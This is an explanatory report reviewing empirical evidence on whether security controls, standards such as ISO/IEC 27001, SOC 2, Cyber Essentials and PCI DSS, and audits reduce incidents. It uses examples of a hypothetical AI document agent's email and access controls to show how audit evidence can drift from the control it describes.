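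Reverse causation could explain some of this. The main analysis used each hospital's average number of technologies over the whole period, so a hospital that bought encryption after a breach in 2006 would count as having more security than a similar hospital without a breach. Angst and colleagues tested for this by checking whether security in one year predicted breaches in later years, and vice versa, and their results stayed largely the same. They suggest instead that hospitals known for advanced security may attract hackers, or that a hospital with more security technology has more to protect. Technology that detects intrusions may also have found breaches that other hospitals missed.

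Some evidence on timing is positive. Gandal and colleagues cite a 2014 study in which Kwon and Johnson separated security investments made before a hospital's first breach from those made afterwards. Hospitals that invested before a breach were less likely to have one later. The two studies use similar data but reach different conclusions about whether investing early helps hospitals in general, so the question is still open. Neither gives an auditor much reason to treat a long list of security products as a sign of low risk.

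### Six basic controls in Israel

Gandal and colleagues had better data on which controls firms used. Israel's statistics office sent a survey to 2,500 private firms with more than 10 employees in 2020 and 2021, and 81% responded, because the law required them to. The survey left out agriculture, finance, education and health. It asked about 20 security controls and whether the firm had to handle any cyber attack in the past 12 months. Six of the controls were basic: strong passwords, up-to-date systems, two-factor authentication, malware protection, software that the manufacturer still supports, and encryption.

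In the raw data, firms with more controls had more incidents. After adjusting for size, industry and internet use, each extra control was associated with a 2.3 percentage point higher chance of an incident, and having all six basic controls with a 9.5 percentage point higher chance. Gandal and colleagues assumed that many firms had added controls after an attack or because they expected one, so they did not conclude that the controls caused incidents.

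To get around this, they used an *instrumental variable*, which is something that affects how many controls a firm has but has no other connection to whether the firm suffers an incident. A lottery that gave free security software to random firms would be ideal. Winners would have more software than losers only because of luck, so any difference in incidents between them would be due to the software.

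Without such a lottery, Gandal and colleagues used more than 140 pages of security guidance that Israel's cyber directorate published in June 2017. Of the 993 surveyed firms that said they knew of the guidance, 384 said they had fully implemented it. The guidance came out at least two years before the incidents in the survey, so firms that followed it probably had their controls in place before those incidents.

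The calculation then has two steps. After adjusting for size, industry and internet use, firms that had fully implemented the guidance were 15.4 points more likely to have all six basic controls. They were also about 5.8 points less likely to have had an incident, a figure that follows from the published estimates. If the controls explain the whole difference in incidents, their effect is:

−5.8 ÷ 15.4 ≈ −0.38

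For the riskiest firms, which have high revenue and many employees, use cloud services and sell online, the predicted chance of an incident falls from 80% to 42%, a drop of 38 percentage points.

This effect is very large for six fairly simple measures, but the estimate is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 81 points to a rise of about 5 points. If the controls had no effect, chance would produce an estimate at least this far from zero about 9% of the time (two-sided p = 0.09). Gandal and colleagues call the result statistically significant, but it misses the usual 5% threshold unless one assumes in advance that controls can only help.

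The bigger question is whether the instrument is as good as random, because firms chose whether to implement the guidance and reported on it themselves. Gandal and colleagues treat a firm's report that it implemented the guidance as a sign of vigilance, and argue that vigilance affects incidents only through the controls. But a vigilant firm might also train its staff better, respond faster to warnings or refuse risky business partners. If so, the estimated effect of the controls includes the benefits of those actions too.

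The survey shows some sign of this. Among firms that had all six basic controls, 47% of those that fully implemented the guidance had an incident, compared with 65% of the rest. Both groups had the same controls, so something else must explain the difference. Gandal and colleagues think firms that did not follow the guidance may have added the controls only after an attack. Another possible explanation is that vigilant firms do other things that prevent incidents.

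The size of the effect also depends on how one measures security. Firms with all six basic controls had 18 of the 20 controls on average, and other firms had 13. When Gandal and colleagues used the total number of controls as the measure, going from 13 to 18 reduced the riskiest firms' chance of an incident from 81% to 58%, a fall of 23 points compared with 38 for having all six basic controls. Firms with the six basic controls tend to have many others too, so a firm that adopted only those six should not expect the full 38-point fall. Gandal and colleagues draw no conclusions about individual controls.

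They also acknowledge that their instrument is imperfect, because some firms may have followed the guidance in response to an attack. They argue that this would make the true effect of controls larger than their estimate. The bias could also run in the other direction, because a firm that had just suffered an attack might have discovered gaps in its security and become less willing to say it had fully implemented anything. Vigilant firms would then appear to have fewer incidents partly because firms that had incidents had changed their answers.

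The outcome measure is also broad, because "handling" an attack includes attempts that failed. Of the 993 firms, 46% said they had handled an attack. Only about a tenth of firms with an incident reported any harm, so Gandal and colleagues could not study harm. Basic controls can reduce the number of attacks a firm has to handle, for example when software blocks a malicious file before anybody needs to act, but this reduction does not show how much losses fall.

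Despite these problems, the study is useful because the estimated effect changes from positive to negative once the researchers try to account for timing. It supports the link between working controls and fewer incidents, but it is much weaker evidence that telling firms to adopt controls helps. Firms that had fully implemented the guidance had an average of 15.8 controls, and the others had 14.7. Even if the guidance, which is more than 140 pages long, caused the whole difference, it added about one control per firm. No auditor checked the answers, so the study cannot show what an audit would add.

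### What random inspections do

Workplace safety has better evidence on what outside checks add, because regulators have sometimes chosen at random which workplaces to inspect. Between 1996 and 2006, California's safety regulator randomly selected workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones it had not selected. Injuries fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison group (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. They found no sign that inspections reduced sales, jobs or the firms' chances of survival.

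Levine (2012), in testimony to Congress under the same title, explained why earlier comparisons had been unreliable. Inspectors often visit workplaces that have just had an accident, so inspected workplaces tend to have more injuries to begin with. Injury rates also tend to fall after an unusually bad year, whether or not an inspector visits. And inspectors often tell firms to keep better injury records, which raises the number of recorded injuries. The researchers avoided this last problem by counting workers' compensation claims, because inspections give firms no new reason to file or withhold them.

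Researchers studying compliance schemes for AI agents will need a similar measure that better logging does not change, such as customer refunds or insurance claims.

The California study was not quite a randomised trial, although Levine described it as one. The U.S. Department of Labor points out, in a review with the same title as the study, that the researchers did not have the list from which the regulator drew its random selection. They instead built a comparison group by matching firms on industry, region and size, and it may have included some that the regulator had selected but never inspected. The two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections, which is reassuring. The department rated the evidence of causation as moderate.

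The same three researchers later studied inspections assigned by a real lottery. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, which funded the work, reports that between 2001 and 2010 the federal safety regulator chose at random among 13,251 of the country's most hazardous workplaces. Being on the inspection list led to 3% fewer injuries that caused time off work over that year and the next three. Inspectors visited about 80% of the selected workplaces, and the reduction for those was 4%, or 0.8 fewer injuries per inspection. The p-value was 0.07, which also falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

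The effect is less than half the size of California's, although the studies covered different workplaces and different injuries. The federal estimate is probably a little low, since inspectors also visited 24% of the comparison workplaces within three years. Even a small effect can be worth paying for. An inspection cost the regulator about $3,400, or about $4,250 for each serious injury avoided, not counting what employers spent on improvements.

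Together, the two studies make it likely that outside inspections can reduce harm. It is less clear how far this applies to certification, because a government inspector can fine a company and, unlike a certifier, does not depend on it for payment. The inspections also enforced rules about physical dangers. A machine guard keeps working from year to year, but attackers look for another way in when a control stops them. An agent's own errors, such as deleting the wrong folder, are more like factory hazards, so inspection might reduce them more than it reduces deliberate misuse.

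Levine also warned against judging voluntary schemes by their members. The federal regulator runs a safety programme whose members have far fewer injuries than average, but a company can join only if its injury rate is already below average. Suppose 100 companies with average injury rates adopt the programme's methods, and the methods have no effect. After two years, some will have fewer injuries by luck, and only those can join. The programme's members will then show a real fall in injuries since adopting the methods, even though the methods didn't cause it.

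A certificate for AI agents could create the same illusion if it required a period without incidents. To avoid this, a study would have to follow every firm that tried to get the certificate, including those that failed.

### ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2

No study from 2024 to 2026 appears to isolate the effect of ISO/IEC 27001 or SOC 2 on breaches. *Exploring the Adoption of the International Information Security Management System Standard* (Özmen, Heikkilä and Ojanen, 2026) reviewed the research on ISO/IEC 27001 and found that it is mostly about why organisations adopt the standard and what stops them. A few studies measure financial outcomes, which are weak evidence of whether certification reduces incidents. Two found no gain in share prices after certification, another found that investors reacted well, and a fourth linked certification to higher profits and productivity.

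The most relevant study is Mirtsch's (2023) survey of German organisations, in *Adoption of the Information Security Management System Standard ISO/IEC 27001*. Mirtsch distinguished certified organisations from those that follow the standard without a certificate. Özmen and colleagues report that the certified organisations had fewer breaches. This comparison is better than most because both groups had adopted the same standard, so the difference might reflect what the outside audit adds.

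But selection could also explain the difference. Mirtsch, Kinne and Blind found that larger and more innovative German firms were more likely to hold the certificate, and that almost half of the certified firms sold information and communications services. A software company probably knows more about security than a furniture maker, whether or not it is certified. Its size and internet presence also make it a more attractive target, so selection could bias the comparison in either direction.

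Firms may also get certified mainly to show customers what they already do. Mirtsch, Pohlisch and Blind (2025) studied certification in 128 countries between 2006 and 2017, and their results suggest that organisations may use it as a signal, especially where regulation is less strict. If a supplier was already careful, getting the certificate did not prevent any breaches.

SOC 2 has received even less attention from researchers. *Cyber Risk and Voluntary Service Organization Control (SOC) Audits*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, notes that recent surveys of auditing research focus almost entirely on financial statement audits. Companies usually share their SOC 2 reports only with customers, so researchers can't easily find out which companies have one, let alone what the auditor found.

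An insurer or a large buyer could get much better evidence by offering free certification to a random half of the companies that want it, then comparing claims from all the companies in each half. A firm that uses AI agents could randomise a control within its own operations. For example, the document agent's mail gateway could check for a valid approval on a random half of low-risk emails, and the firm could compare how many in each half went to the wrong person.

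The main obstacle would be sample size. If one email in 400 goes wrong without the check, and the check prevents half of those mistakes, the firm would need about 37,500 emails to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level. At 400 emails a month, that would take almost eight years. A company that supplies agents to a thousand such firms could collect that many in about three days.

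## Why having a required control may not protect

A security team can install every control that a standard requires, report this honestly to the auditor, and still get little protection. The controls may cover only some of the systems, or the standard may require controls that stop few attacks. Field data on which controls are associated with fewer incidents show how often this happens.

### Ranking controls by results

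Woods and Seymour (2023), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, collected studies that linked security controls to incidents at organisations. They included a study if it used data from systems that real attackers could reach, tested the effect of controls, procedures or technologies, and measured an outcome that mattered to the organisation as a whole. These criteria rule out, for example, a laboratory test of how many viruses an antivirus program detects. They also excluded studies from before 2017 because threats had changed since then, notably with the spread of ransomware. That left 18 studies, 11 from industry and seven from universities.

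The 18 studies contained 128 coefficients, each describing how one control relates to one outcome. Woods and Seymour could not average them, because one study measured insurance claims, another infected devices and another the cost of a breach. Instead, they grouped similar controls and looked for those that consistently ranked near the top across studies. Such a ranking suggests which control to start with, but not how much risk it removes. It also favours controls that are visible in internet scans of a company's systems, since most of the studies collected their data that way.

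Reducing the *attack surface*, the parts of a system that an attacker can reach, came first. Part of the attack surface comes with a company's size. In a study of web-hosting companies, the number of addresses and domains a company managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse, and adding tens of security indicators explained only another 3%. Companies can reduce the rest of the attack surface by *hardening* their systems, which means closing unused entry points and replacing weak default settings.

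Patching speed came second. Policyholders of the insurer Coalition with one unresolved critical vulnerability were 33% more likely to make a claim. Those running software that its maker no longer supported or patched were 3.69 times as likely to make one.

The largest figure for hardening comes from the insurance broker Marsh McLennan. Its *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* compared companies' answers to a security questionnaire with a year of incidents reported to insurers. Companies without tools that automatically enforce secure settings were 5.58 times as likely to report an incident as companies with them.

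That figure probably depends on the very few companies that lacked such tools, because 96% said they had them. Across all industries, 9.6% of companies had an incident. If both percentages describe the same companies, the incident rate was about 8% with the tools and 45% without them. Companies without the tools may well have had many other weaknesses, and Marsh McLennan looked at each control in isolation.

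Even if the tools caused the whole difference, requiring them everywhere would only lower the overall rate from 9.6% to about 8.1%, because nearly every company already has them. Patching high-severity vulnerabilities within seven days had a much lower ratio, 2.19, but only 24% of companies aimed to do it, so by the same calculation, making every company do it would lower the rate to about 5.0%. A requirement only helps organisations that don't already meet it, so the control with the largest effect is not always the best one to require.

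The patching question also asked about a company's *target*. A company could honestly answer yes and still miss the target every month.

### Multi-factor authentication

Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a second proof of identity besides a password, such as a code from a phone app. It protects individual accounts extremely well, but the evidence that it protects whole companies is much weaker.

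Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023), in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, studied business accounts on the login service of Microsoft, their employer. Microsoft can't count compromised accounts directly, because many victims change their password and tell nobody. Specialists therefore reviewed a sample of accounts with suspicious activity, and the researchers used a random sample of all accounts to scale up the result. They estimated that over five months in 2022, attackers compromised 1.0071% of accounts without MFA and 0.0079% of accounts with it. The reduction in risk is:

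1 − 0.0079 ÷ 1.0071 ≈ 99.2%

People with MFA may also be more careful in other ways, but another result suggests this explains little of the difference. The study included 7,861 accounts with MFA where an attacker had a leaked password and tried to use it. MFA stopped 98.6% of these attacks, most of which would probably have succeeded without it.

Marsh McLennan's questionnaire had three questions about MFA. Companies that required it for remote logins were somewhat less likely to have an incident (a ratio of 1.25), but those that required it for administrator accounts or for the most sensitive data were slightly more likely to have one (ratios of 0.85 and 0.84). Companies that required it in all three places did better, with a ratio of 1.44.

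Woods and Seymour describe MFA as the least effective of the 11 controls that Marsh McLennan tested. This is a little misleading, because the questionnaire had hundreds of questions and Marsh McLennan published only the ten strongest results, plus MFA. Still, MFA's result of 1.44 is far from what a 99% reduction would suggest.

One explanation is patchy coverage. Suppose a company has 1,000 accounts, and each has the risk that Meyer and colleagues estimated, independently of the others:

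| Accounts with MFA | Chance that attackers compromise at least one account |
|---|---|
| None | More than 99.9% |
| 900 | 66% |
| 950 | 44% |
| All 1,000 | 8% |

The company with 90% coverage is still about two-thirds as likely to lose an account as the company with none, even though MFA works almost perfectly wherever it is switched on. An attacker who looks for the uncovered accounts would succeed even more often. Most compromised accounts don't lead to an insurance claim, so these percentages don't estimate the outcome Marsh McLennan measured, but the same pattern could explain its result.

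Attackers can also bypass the login page that MFA protects, for example by exploiting an unpatched server. If half of all incidents start without a login, even perfect MFA could only halve the number of incidents, which would give a ratio of 2.

Woods and Seymour suggest that Marsh McLennan's clients may face more capable attackers. In a Google study, a prompt on the user's device stopped 94% of attacks that began with phishing, but only 76% of attacks aimed at a particular person.

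The result could also reflect differences between companies, which Marsh McLennan did not adjust for. If companies adopted MFA in response to attacks, it would look less effective than it is. But another study found that ransomware victims with MFA paid the ransom less often than those without it (69% against 81%), although MFA does not restore encrypted files. Woods and Seymour think companies with MFA are probably better at security in general, which would make MFA look more effective than it is.

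These data can't show how much each explanation contributes, but newer figures give some support to the explanation that implementation is patchy or weak. According to Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025), between 90% and 100% of companies in Marsh's latest data had adopted MFA, so knowing whether a company has it hardly distinguishes it from others any more. But Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reports that companies with phishing-resistant MFA were 9% less likely to have a breach than companies with other kinds. Each additional 25% of laptops and workstations covered by attack-detection software was associated with a 10% lower likelihood of a breach. These correlations are modest, but a checklist that records only whether a control exists would not capture the differences in type and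 coverage behind them.

### Does implementation matter more than adoption?

Woods and Seymour conclude that how an organisation implements a control matters more than whether it has the control. They infer that laws requiring specific controls are unlikely to reduce risk.

The MFA results support the first claim, but the second is less convincing. The highest ratio in Marsh McLennan's study came from a yes-or-no question about whether tools "enforce and redeploy" settings. A company that had only written its settings down could not truthfully say yes. The patching question similarly specified seven days. A requirement can therefore include some of the implementation. The reviewed studies mostly compared organisations with different controls, which does not test what happens when a government requires one. One of them, the Israeli study discussed earlier, estimated a large benefit from six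 basic controls.

Both authors have ties to Coalition, an insurer whose data they reviewed. Seymour joined the company as head of regulatory risk and policy in June 2023, about six weeks before the journal received the paper. Lawfare's author biography, *Daniel Woods*, lists Woods as a security researcher at Coalition and a university lecturer. Coalition's claims report is one of the 18 studies and the source of the 3.69 figure, yet the paper's disclosure statement reports no potential conflict of interest. The ranking does not depend much on Coalition, since several other companies' data also put hardening and patching near the top. The ties matter more for the advice against mandates, because insurers set their own security conditions and have a commercial interest in what governments require.

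Evidence that security controls work is still scarce. The American think tank FDD (2026) wrote in a public comment in May that controls with empirical support "remain few and far between".

### The 99% claim for Cyber Essentials

Cyber Essentials seems to be an exception. DSIT repeats a claim that the scheme's five controls stop up to 99% of vulnerabilities that attackers can exploit over the internet. The figure comes from *Basic Cyber Hygiene*, a government-sponsored study by Such, Ciholas and colleagues.

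Such and colleagues randomly chose 200 software vulnerabilities from the 10,488 that a public database had listed over two years. They then examined four small businesses: a finance firm, a specialist scientific group, a web developer and a hotel. They describe interviewing the firms and reviewing their networks, although Woods and Seymour call the firms hypothetical. Only the test of the controls was hypothetical. For each of the 137 vulnerabilities that affected at least one firm, two researchers independently judged whether the five controls would protect against it if the firms had them in place.

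| Judgment | Vulnerabilities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fully mitigated | 95 | 69.3% |
| Partly mitigated | 40 | 29.2% |
| Not mitigated | 2 | 1.5% |

The 99% is the sum of the first two rows, rounded up. For 38 of the 40 partly mitigated vulnerabilities, protection depended on the software's maker releasing a patch, and the firm would be exposed until then. A fairer summary would be that the controls fully mitigate about two thirds of these vulnerabilities.

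Attackers choose vulnerabilities that work rather than choosing at random, so the share of vulnerabilities mitigated doesn't equal the share of attacks stopped. Woods and Seymour cite research showing that attackers only ever exploit about 5% of known vulnerabilities, which would be about seven of the 137. If both of the unmitigated vulnerabilities were among those seven, the controls would fully or partly cover five of them, or 71%. If neither was, the controls would fully or partly cover all seven. The study can't show which case is closer to the truth.

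Late patching lowers the figure further. Patch management contributed more to the result than any other control, but Such and colleagues assumed that firms install patches promptly and correctly. Many don't, and a vulnerability counted as fully mitigated in the study stays open until the firm installs the patch. Only 53% of the companies in Marsh McLennan's 2023 report even aimed to patch critical vulnerabilities within a week.

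Such and colleagues also excluded phishing, insiders and targeted attacks. In *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls*, Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 45 real breaches and looked for points where a control could have protected the victim. They added backups, encryption, staff training, written policies and monitoring because Cyber Essentials did not include every control they needed. Nine of the breaches involved ransomware, where backups help a victim to recover.

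The simulation makes it plausible that Cyber Essentials prevents many simple attacks, but it provides very little evidence about AI agents. User access control, the control most relevant to the document agent, contributed least to the result, as expected in a test of outsiders exploiting faulty software.

### Gaps in the standards themselves

An organisation can also follow a standard perfectly and still be insecure because the standard has a gap. In *Compliance Cautions*, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) looked for such gaps in three American standards, covering federal tax information, payment cards and the electricity grid. At least three of the six researchers read each standard line by line, assuming that an organisation did exactly what the text required and nothing more. This assumption has some basis in practice, since all four compliance experts they consulted had seen auditors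 use these documents as checklists.

The researchers found 148 security concerns and asked the experts, who worked with the standards, to check 49 of them:

| Standard | Controls | Concerns | Checked | Confirmed | Plausible | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax information (IRS) | 309 | 81 | 20 | 17 | 1 | 2 |
| Payment cards (PCI DSS) | 851 | 46 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Electricity grid (NERC) | 79 | 21 | 9 | 1 | 7 | 1 |

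About half of the 148 concerns were about processes that the standard did not describe in enough detail. For example, the tax standard required technicians to restore a system from backup after an attack, but not to check first whether the attacker had infected the backup too.

Some requirements made security worse. The tax standard forced users to change their passwords regularly, which encourages them to write passwords down near their desks. The payment card standard required extra audit checks only for companies that used automated monitoring, so a company could avoid the risk of failing them by not using it.

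The experts confirmed that these weaknesses exist in practice, but not that anyone exploited them. Most of the 49 were among the more serious concerns, so the share that experts confirmed may not apply to the rest. The experts for the tax standard said their organisation had defences beyond what the standard required, which dealt with several of the problems. The researchers read versions of the standards from 2014 and 2016, and the payment card council has since accepted at least one of their corrections. The study did not test whether organisations would be safer without the standards.

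Two of the concerns are especially relevant to agents. The tax standard limited access to people with a "need to know" but did not limit access by machines. A firm could comply with that rule and still give an agent access to every tax record the firm holds. The standards also often did not specify who must carry out a task. Under the tax standard, someone from recruitment with no security training could review the access policy. P-7, the document agent's email policy, has a similar weakness, because the person who approves an email does not have to know anything about the client or the file.

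### Short lists and broad standards

Much of this evidence counts against broad standards more than against compliance in general. ISO/IEC 27001 lets an organisation choose many of its own controls, while Cyber Essentials requires five specific ones. DSIT surveyed 53 organisations that had ISO/IEC 27001 certification but not Cyber Essentials, and 42% of them said they met only some of the five controls.

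That is about 22 organisations, and with sampling error alone, the true share could be roughly 30% to 55%. Nobody checked the answers. Some may have had good reasons for lacking the controls, or may have had them only on the systems their certificate covered. Still, the result shows that an organisation can pass an audit of its whole management system and lack protections that the British government considers basic.

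Supporters of short lists argue that a small organisation can finish one and that an assessor can check each item. In *Applying a Practical, Evidence-Based Approach to Cybersecurity Controls*, CACR, a research centre at Indiana University, describes how it made such a list for local governments. It took three studies that had each used a different method to find the most useful controls, then kept the 12 safeguards that appeared in the most studies. Three of the 12 require MFA, and others restrict administrator privileges or require isolated backups.

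Agreement between studies is a sensible way to choose safeguards, but nobody has yet shown that governments using this list have fewer incidents. The list also conflicts with Woods and Seymour's ranking on an important point, because none of its 12 safeguards is about installing security patches quickly, which they ranked second.

A specific list can also waste effort. A rule to patch every vulnerability within a fixed number of days would make firms spend most of their effort on the 95% that attackers never use. Woods and Seymour prefer that governments publish better information, such as the American cybersecurity agency's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. A short standard could combine the two approaches by requiring firms to patch whatever is in the catalogue. The requirement would stay specific while the catalogue changed with the attacks.

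Weak evidence suggests that broad standards help too. *Measuring likelihood in cybersecurity* (2025) reports that incidents fell by an average of 35% after 15 organisations adopted controls chosen for their own risks. Four finance organisations improved by only 4% to 9%, which the paper attributes to rules such as PCI DSS and ISO/IEC 27001 having already made them more secure. But the study had no control group, and the new controls may have suited those four less well.

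On balance, a short list is better when the main threats are common and somebody has tested the controls against them. A broad standard is more useful when an organisation's risks are unusual, because no list will cover them. AI agents are an awkward case because their risks are new to most firms, and the field studies behind existing lists are about stolen passwords and unpatched servers.

Some specific requirements for agents are still easy to justify from how the agent works. A broad standard might require the document agent's owner to "manage the risks of external communication", which P-7 arguably does. A specific one could require the mail gateway to refuse any address the task does not need. That rule would have blocked the email to the press even if someone had approved it. It is also the closest thing an agent has to hardening, because it removes a route to harm instead of relying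 on a person to guard it.

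## How audit evidence drifts away from the control it describes

Suppose the firm adopts that rule, and its mail gateway refuses every address the document agent does not need. To confirm this, an auditor may look only at the written policy, a screenshot of the gateway's settings and a manager's signed review, without ever sending a test email. All three can stay the same while the gateway changes. *Drift* is the growing difference between what these records show and what the control does, and it can happen even if nobody at the firm lies.

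### Why paperwork and work come apart

The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) described the general problem in *Institutionalized Organizations*. They distinguished an organisation's formal structure, which includes its departments, job titles, programmes and policies, from its daily work. They argued that organisations adopt formal structures partly because governments, customers and professions expect them to, and not only because the structures help to coordinate work, as the usual theory held. An organisation that meets these expectations gains legitimacy and resources, whether or not the structure improves its work.

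General rules may not fit the particular work they govern. A firm that follows every rule to the letter may get less done, while one that openly ignores the rules loses the support they bring. Many organisations deal with this by *decoupling*, keeping the structure on display while staff work as circumstances require. They also avoid close inspection, which would expose the difference, and count activities instead of results. "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients," as Meyer and Rowan put it. Similarly, a security team can report how many access reviews it completed rather than how much access it removed.

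Outsiders often go along with evidence that has drifted from the control it describes. A buyer whose policy is to ask suppliers for a certificate has complied once it arrives, and looking more closely would only create work. Each party assumes the others are doing their jobs properly.

Decoupling can happen without fraud. Meyer and Rowan thought that staff committed to the formal structure often work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well, so an organisation can have inaccurate paperwork and good results. They expected decoupling mainly where results are hard to judge, as in schools, whose graduates can't be inspected the way a buyer inspects a car. Security results are also hard to judge, because a year without a breach may be due to good controls or to luck. Their article is theoretical and contains no measurements, and the hospital study of symbolic adoption discussed earlier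 supports it only weakly.

Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, argued in *The Audit Society* (1999, first published in 1997) that audits change the organisations they examine. Political demands for accountability, in Power's account, led organisations to formalise their performance so that auditors could check it, often with harmful side effects. Suppose two colleagues used to talk over every risky email before one of them sent it. An auditor can't examine a conversation, so the firm replaces it with an approval button that records a name and a time. The button produces better evidence, but it may be a worse control than the conversation was. In a later article, *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, Power argues that keeping an audit trail also shapes how people in organisations tend to act, which may help explain why auditing keeps expanding despite widespread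 criticism.

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, pointed out that researchers had mostly studied a gap between policy and practice, where an organisation does not do what its policy says. They thought a gap between means and ends had become more common and more important. An organisation with this second gap follows its policy, but the practice does not serve its goal.

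The document agent can have either problem. The email to the press was a gap between policy and practice, because P-7 required an approval and nobody gave one. An employee who clicks through forty approvals without reading them creates a gap between means and ends. An auditor who compares the policy with the records can find the missing approval but can't tell that the other forty went unread, because their records are complete.

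Bromley and Powell link the gap between means and ends to growing pressure on organisations to be accountable and to do what they say. They argue that when it is hard to tell whether a practice works, monitoring it makes organisations more complicated, keeps them in constant reform and often diverts resources from their main goals. If they are right, stricter audits could make firms follow their policies more closely without making anyone safer.

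### How the gap opens

Sometimes the audited scope leaves out the risky system. A company might certify the platform its customers log in to, but not the test server where a developer tries agents on a copy of customer data. Even if every statement in the audit report is true, a thief can still take the data from the test server. The same problem arises when a supplier runs the agent and the audit carves out the supplier's controls.

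Auditors may also judge a whole year by a sample or a single date. A random sample can miss a failure that lasts for days. If an approval step is off for ten of the year's 250 working days, an auditor who checks four days at random has an 85% chance of missing the failure. If the firm knows the dates in advance, it can make sure everything works on those days, and the auditor will probably find no problems.

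Other evidence shows how a control should work but not whether it does. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026), part of the US government's rules for vetting cloud services, gives the example of a company that says its firewall blocks certain traffic. The firewall's settings are evidence that the control is in place, and figures on how much traffic it blocked and let through are evidence that the control works. The rules require both. For P-7, a screenshot of the approval setting is evidence that the control is in place, and an unapproved test email that the gateway refused is evidence that it works.

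Even good evidence goes out of date when the system changes. Suppose an auditor confirms in March that the agent cannot send attachments without approval. In April the firm connects the agent to a calendar, and the agent can now attach files to meeting invitations, which leave the firm by a different route. The March evidence was accurate when the auditor collected it, but it doesn't cover this new route. Agents are especially prone to this problem because a firm can add a tool in minutes, and a supplier can replace the underlying model without the firm changing anything.

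People improve whatever the organisation measures. If the firm reports the share of the agent's requests that staff approve within ten minutes, staff can raise the figure most easily by approving requests without reading them. This can be worse than stale evidence, because weakening the control improves the figure.

### A review that removes nothing

An access review is a common control in which a manager regularly checks who can use which systems and removes any permission that nobody needs. In a hypothetical firm with 200 permissions, 20 are unnecessary. Most of the 20 belong to people who have changed jobs. One lets the document agent read every client's files, because somebody widened its access for a one-off task in January and never narrowed it. Each quarter the system sends the manager a list of all 200, and the manager selects "keep" for every one and signs before the deadline.

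After a year, the firm can show an auditor four signed lists that record who reviewed the permissions and when, which permissions were listed, and what the manager decided about each one. The firm can truthfully report that it completed 100% of its reviews on time, even though all 20 unnecessary permissions are still in place.

The lists do not show why anyone needs a permission, whether the manager thought about it, or whether the system omitted any accounts. The lack of removals does not prove that the review failed, either, because a firm that withdraws permissions on the day somebody changes jobs might have nothing left to remove.

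An auditor can tell these two firms apart only by comparing the permissions with what each person or agent needs for their current work. Personnel records show who has changed jobs, and system logs show which permissions nobody has used for months. Some unused permissions, such as emergency access, are still necessary, so the auditor would have to ask about those. In the imaginary firm, this test would quickly find people who still had access from old jobs, which the manager had approved quarter after quarter.

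Usage logs would work less well for the agent. If the agent searches every folder it can open whenever it looks for a document, the log will show frequent use of the excess access, and the permission will look necessary. The auditor has to compare the permission with the agent's task, which involves only one folder.

The firm can also test the manager by adding ten harmless but clearly unnecessary permissions before the next review. A manager with only a 30% chance of noticing each one would have about a 3% chance (0.7^10) of missing all ten, so a manager who keeps all ten is probably not reading the list. When a manager does mark a permission for removal, somebody should try to use it a week later to check that it was actually removed.

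This firm complied with its policy if the policy only requires managers to review access every quarter, but not if it requires them to remove unnecessary access every quarter. The second wording also gives an auditor a reason to look for the 20 permissions. An organisation can therefore make its audits more useful by writing the result it wants into the policy.

### Certificates for a deliberately broken shop

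It is hard to measure how often certificates are wrong, because a researcher has to know the system's true state. Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, solved this by building the system themselves.

Online shops that take cards must show their bank that they meet PCI DSS, the payment card standard. Most are too small to need an on-site audit, so they fill in a questionnaire and pay a scanning company to probe their website from outside every quarter. The card industry's council approves scanning companies after testing them on a site of its own.

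The researchers built a working online shop with a dummy payment system and 35 security flaws. Six involved how the shop stored data, such as keeping card numbers unencrypted, and an external scan cannot detect them. A scanner could in principle detect the other 29, and the council's rules required a shop to fix 26 of those before passing. The researchers then tried six scanning services, four of which the council had approved. For each service, they fixed only the flaws it told them to fix, reran the scan, and counted the flaws that remained when the shop passed.

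| Scanning service | Approved by the council | Flaws found, out of 29 | Flaws left when the shop passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| B | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| C and D, which share a scanning system | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| E | No | 16 | 20 |
| F | No | 7 | 25 |

Even the best service certified the shop when it had seven flaws that the rules required it to fix. Two let an attacker send commands to the shop's database through a login form, and another let customers send their login details over an unencrypted connection.

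Some of these failures were due to technical difficulty. Each service sent the shop between about 24,000 and 147,000 requests, so they were clearly trying, and four general-purpose website scanners also missed most of the flaws the researchers gave them to find. But some services found serious flaws and passed the shop anyway. All six noticed that the shop's database was open to connections from the internet, which is an automatic failure under the council's guidelines. Only two treated it as one. The other four issued a certificate even though their own scan reports correctly recorded the open database.

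The test covered only four of the 97 companies the council had approved in 2019, so it cannot give an average for the industry. It is still strong evidence that a certificate can fail to reflect a site's security, because the researchers knew exactly what was wrong with their own site.

Rahaman and colleagues also checked 1,203 live websites that took card payments, using a tool that tested for 17 of the flaws without disrupting the sites. It found that 86% of the sites had at least one flaw that the rules require them to fix, and 94% had at least one flaw of any kind. The researchers checked the results for 100 of the sites by hand and found only one false alarm.

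The 86% figure probably overstates how dangerous the sites were. The most common flaw of this type, on 63% of sites, was loading code from elsewhere without checking that nobody had altered it. The researchers rated this flaw as medium severity, and an attacker has to tamper with the outside code first to exploit it. Only about 14% of sites did not redirect visitors from unencrypted to encrypted connections, 5% had a database open to connections from the internet, and the tool found no database with a default password.

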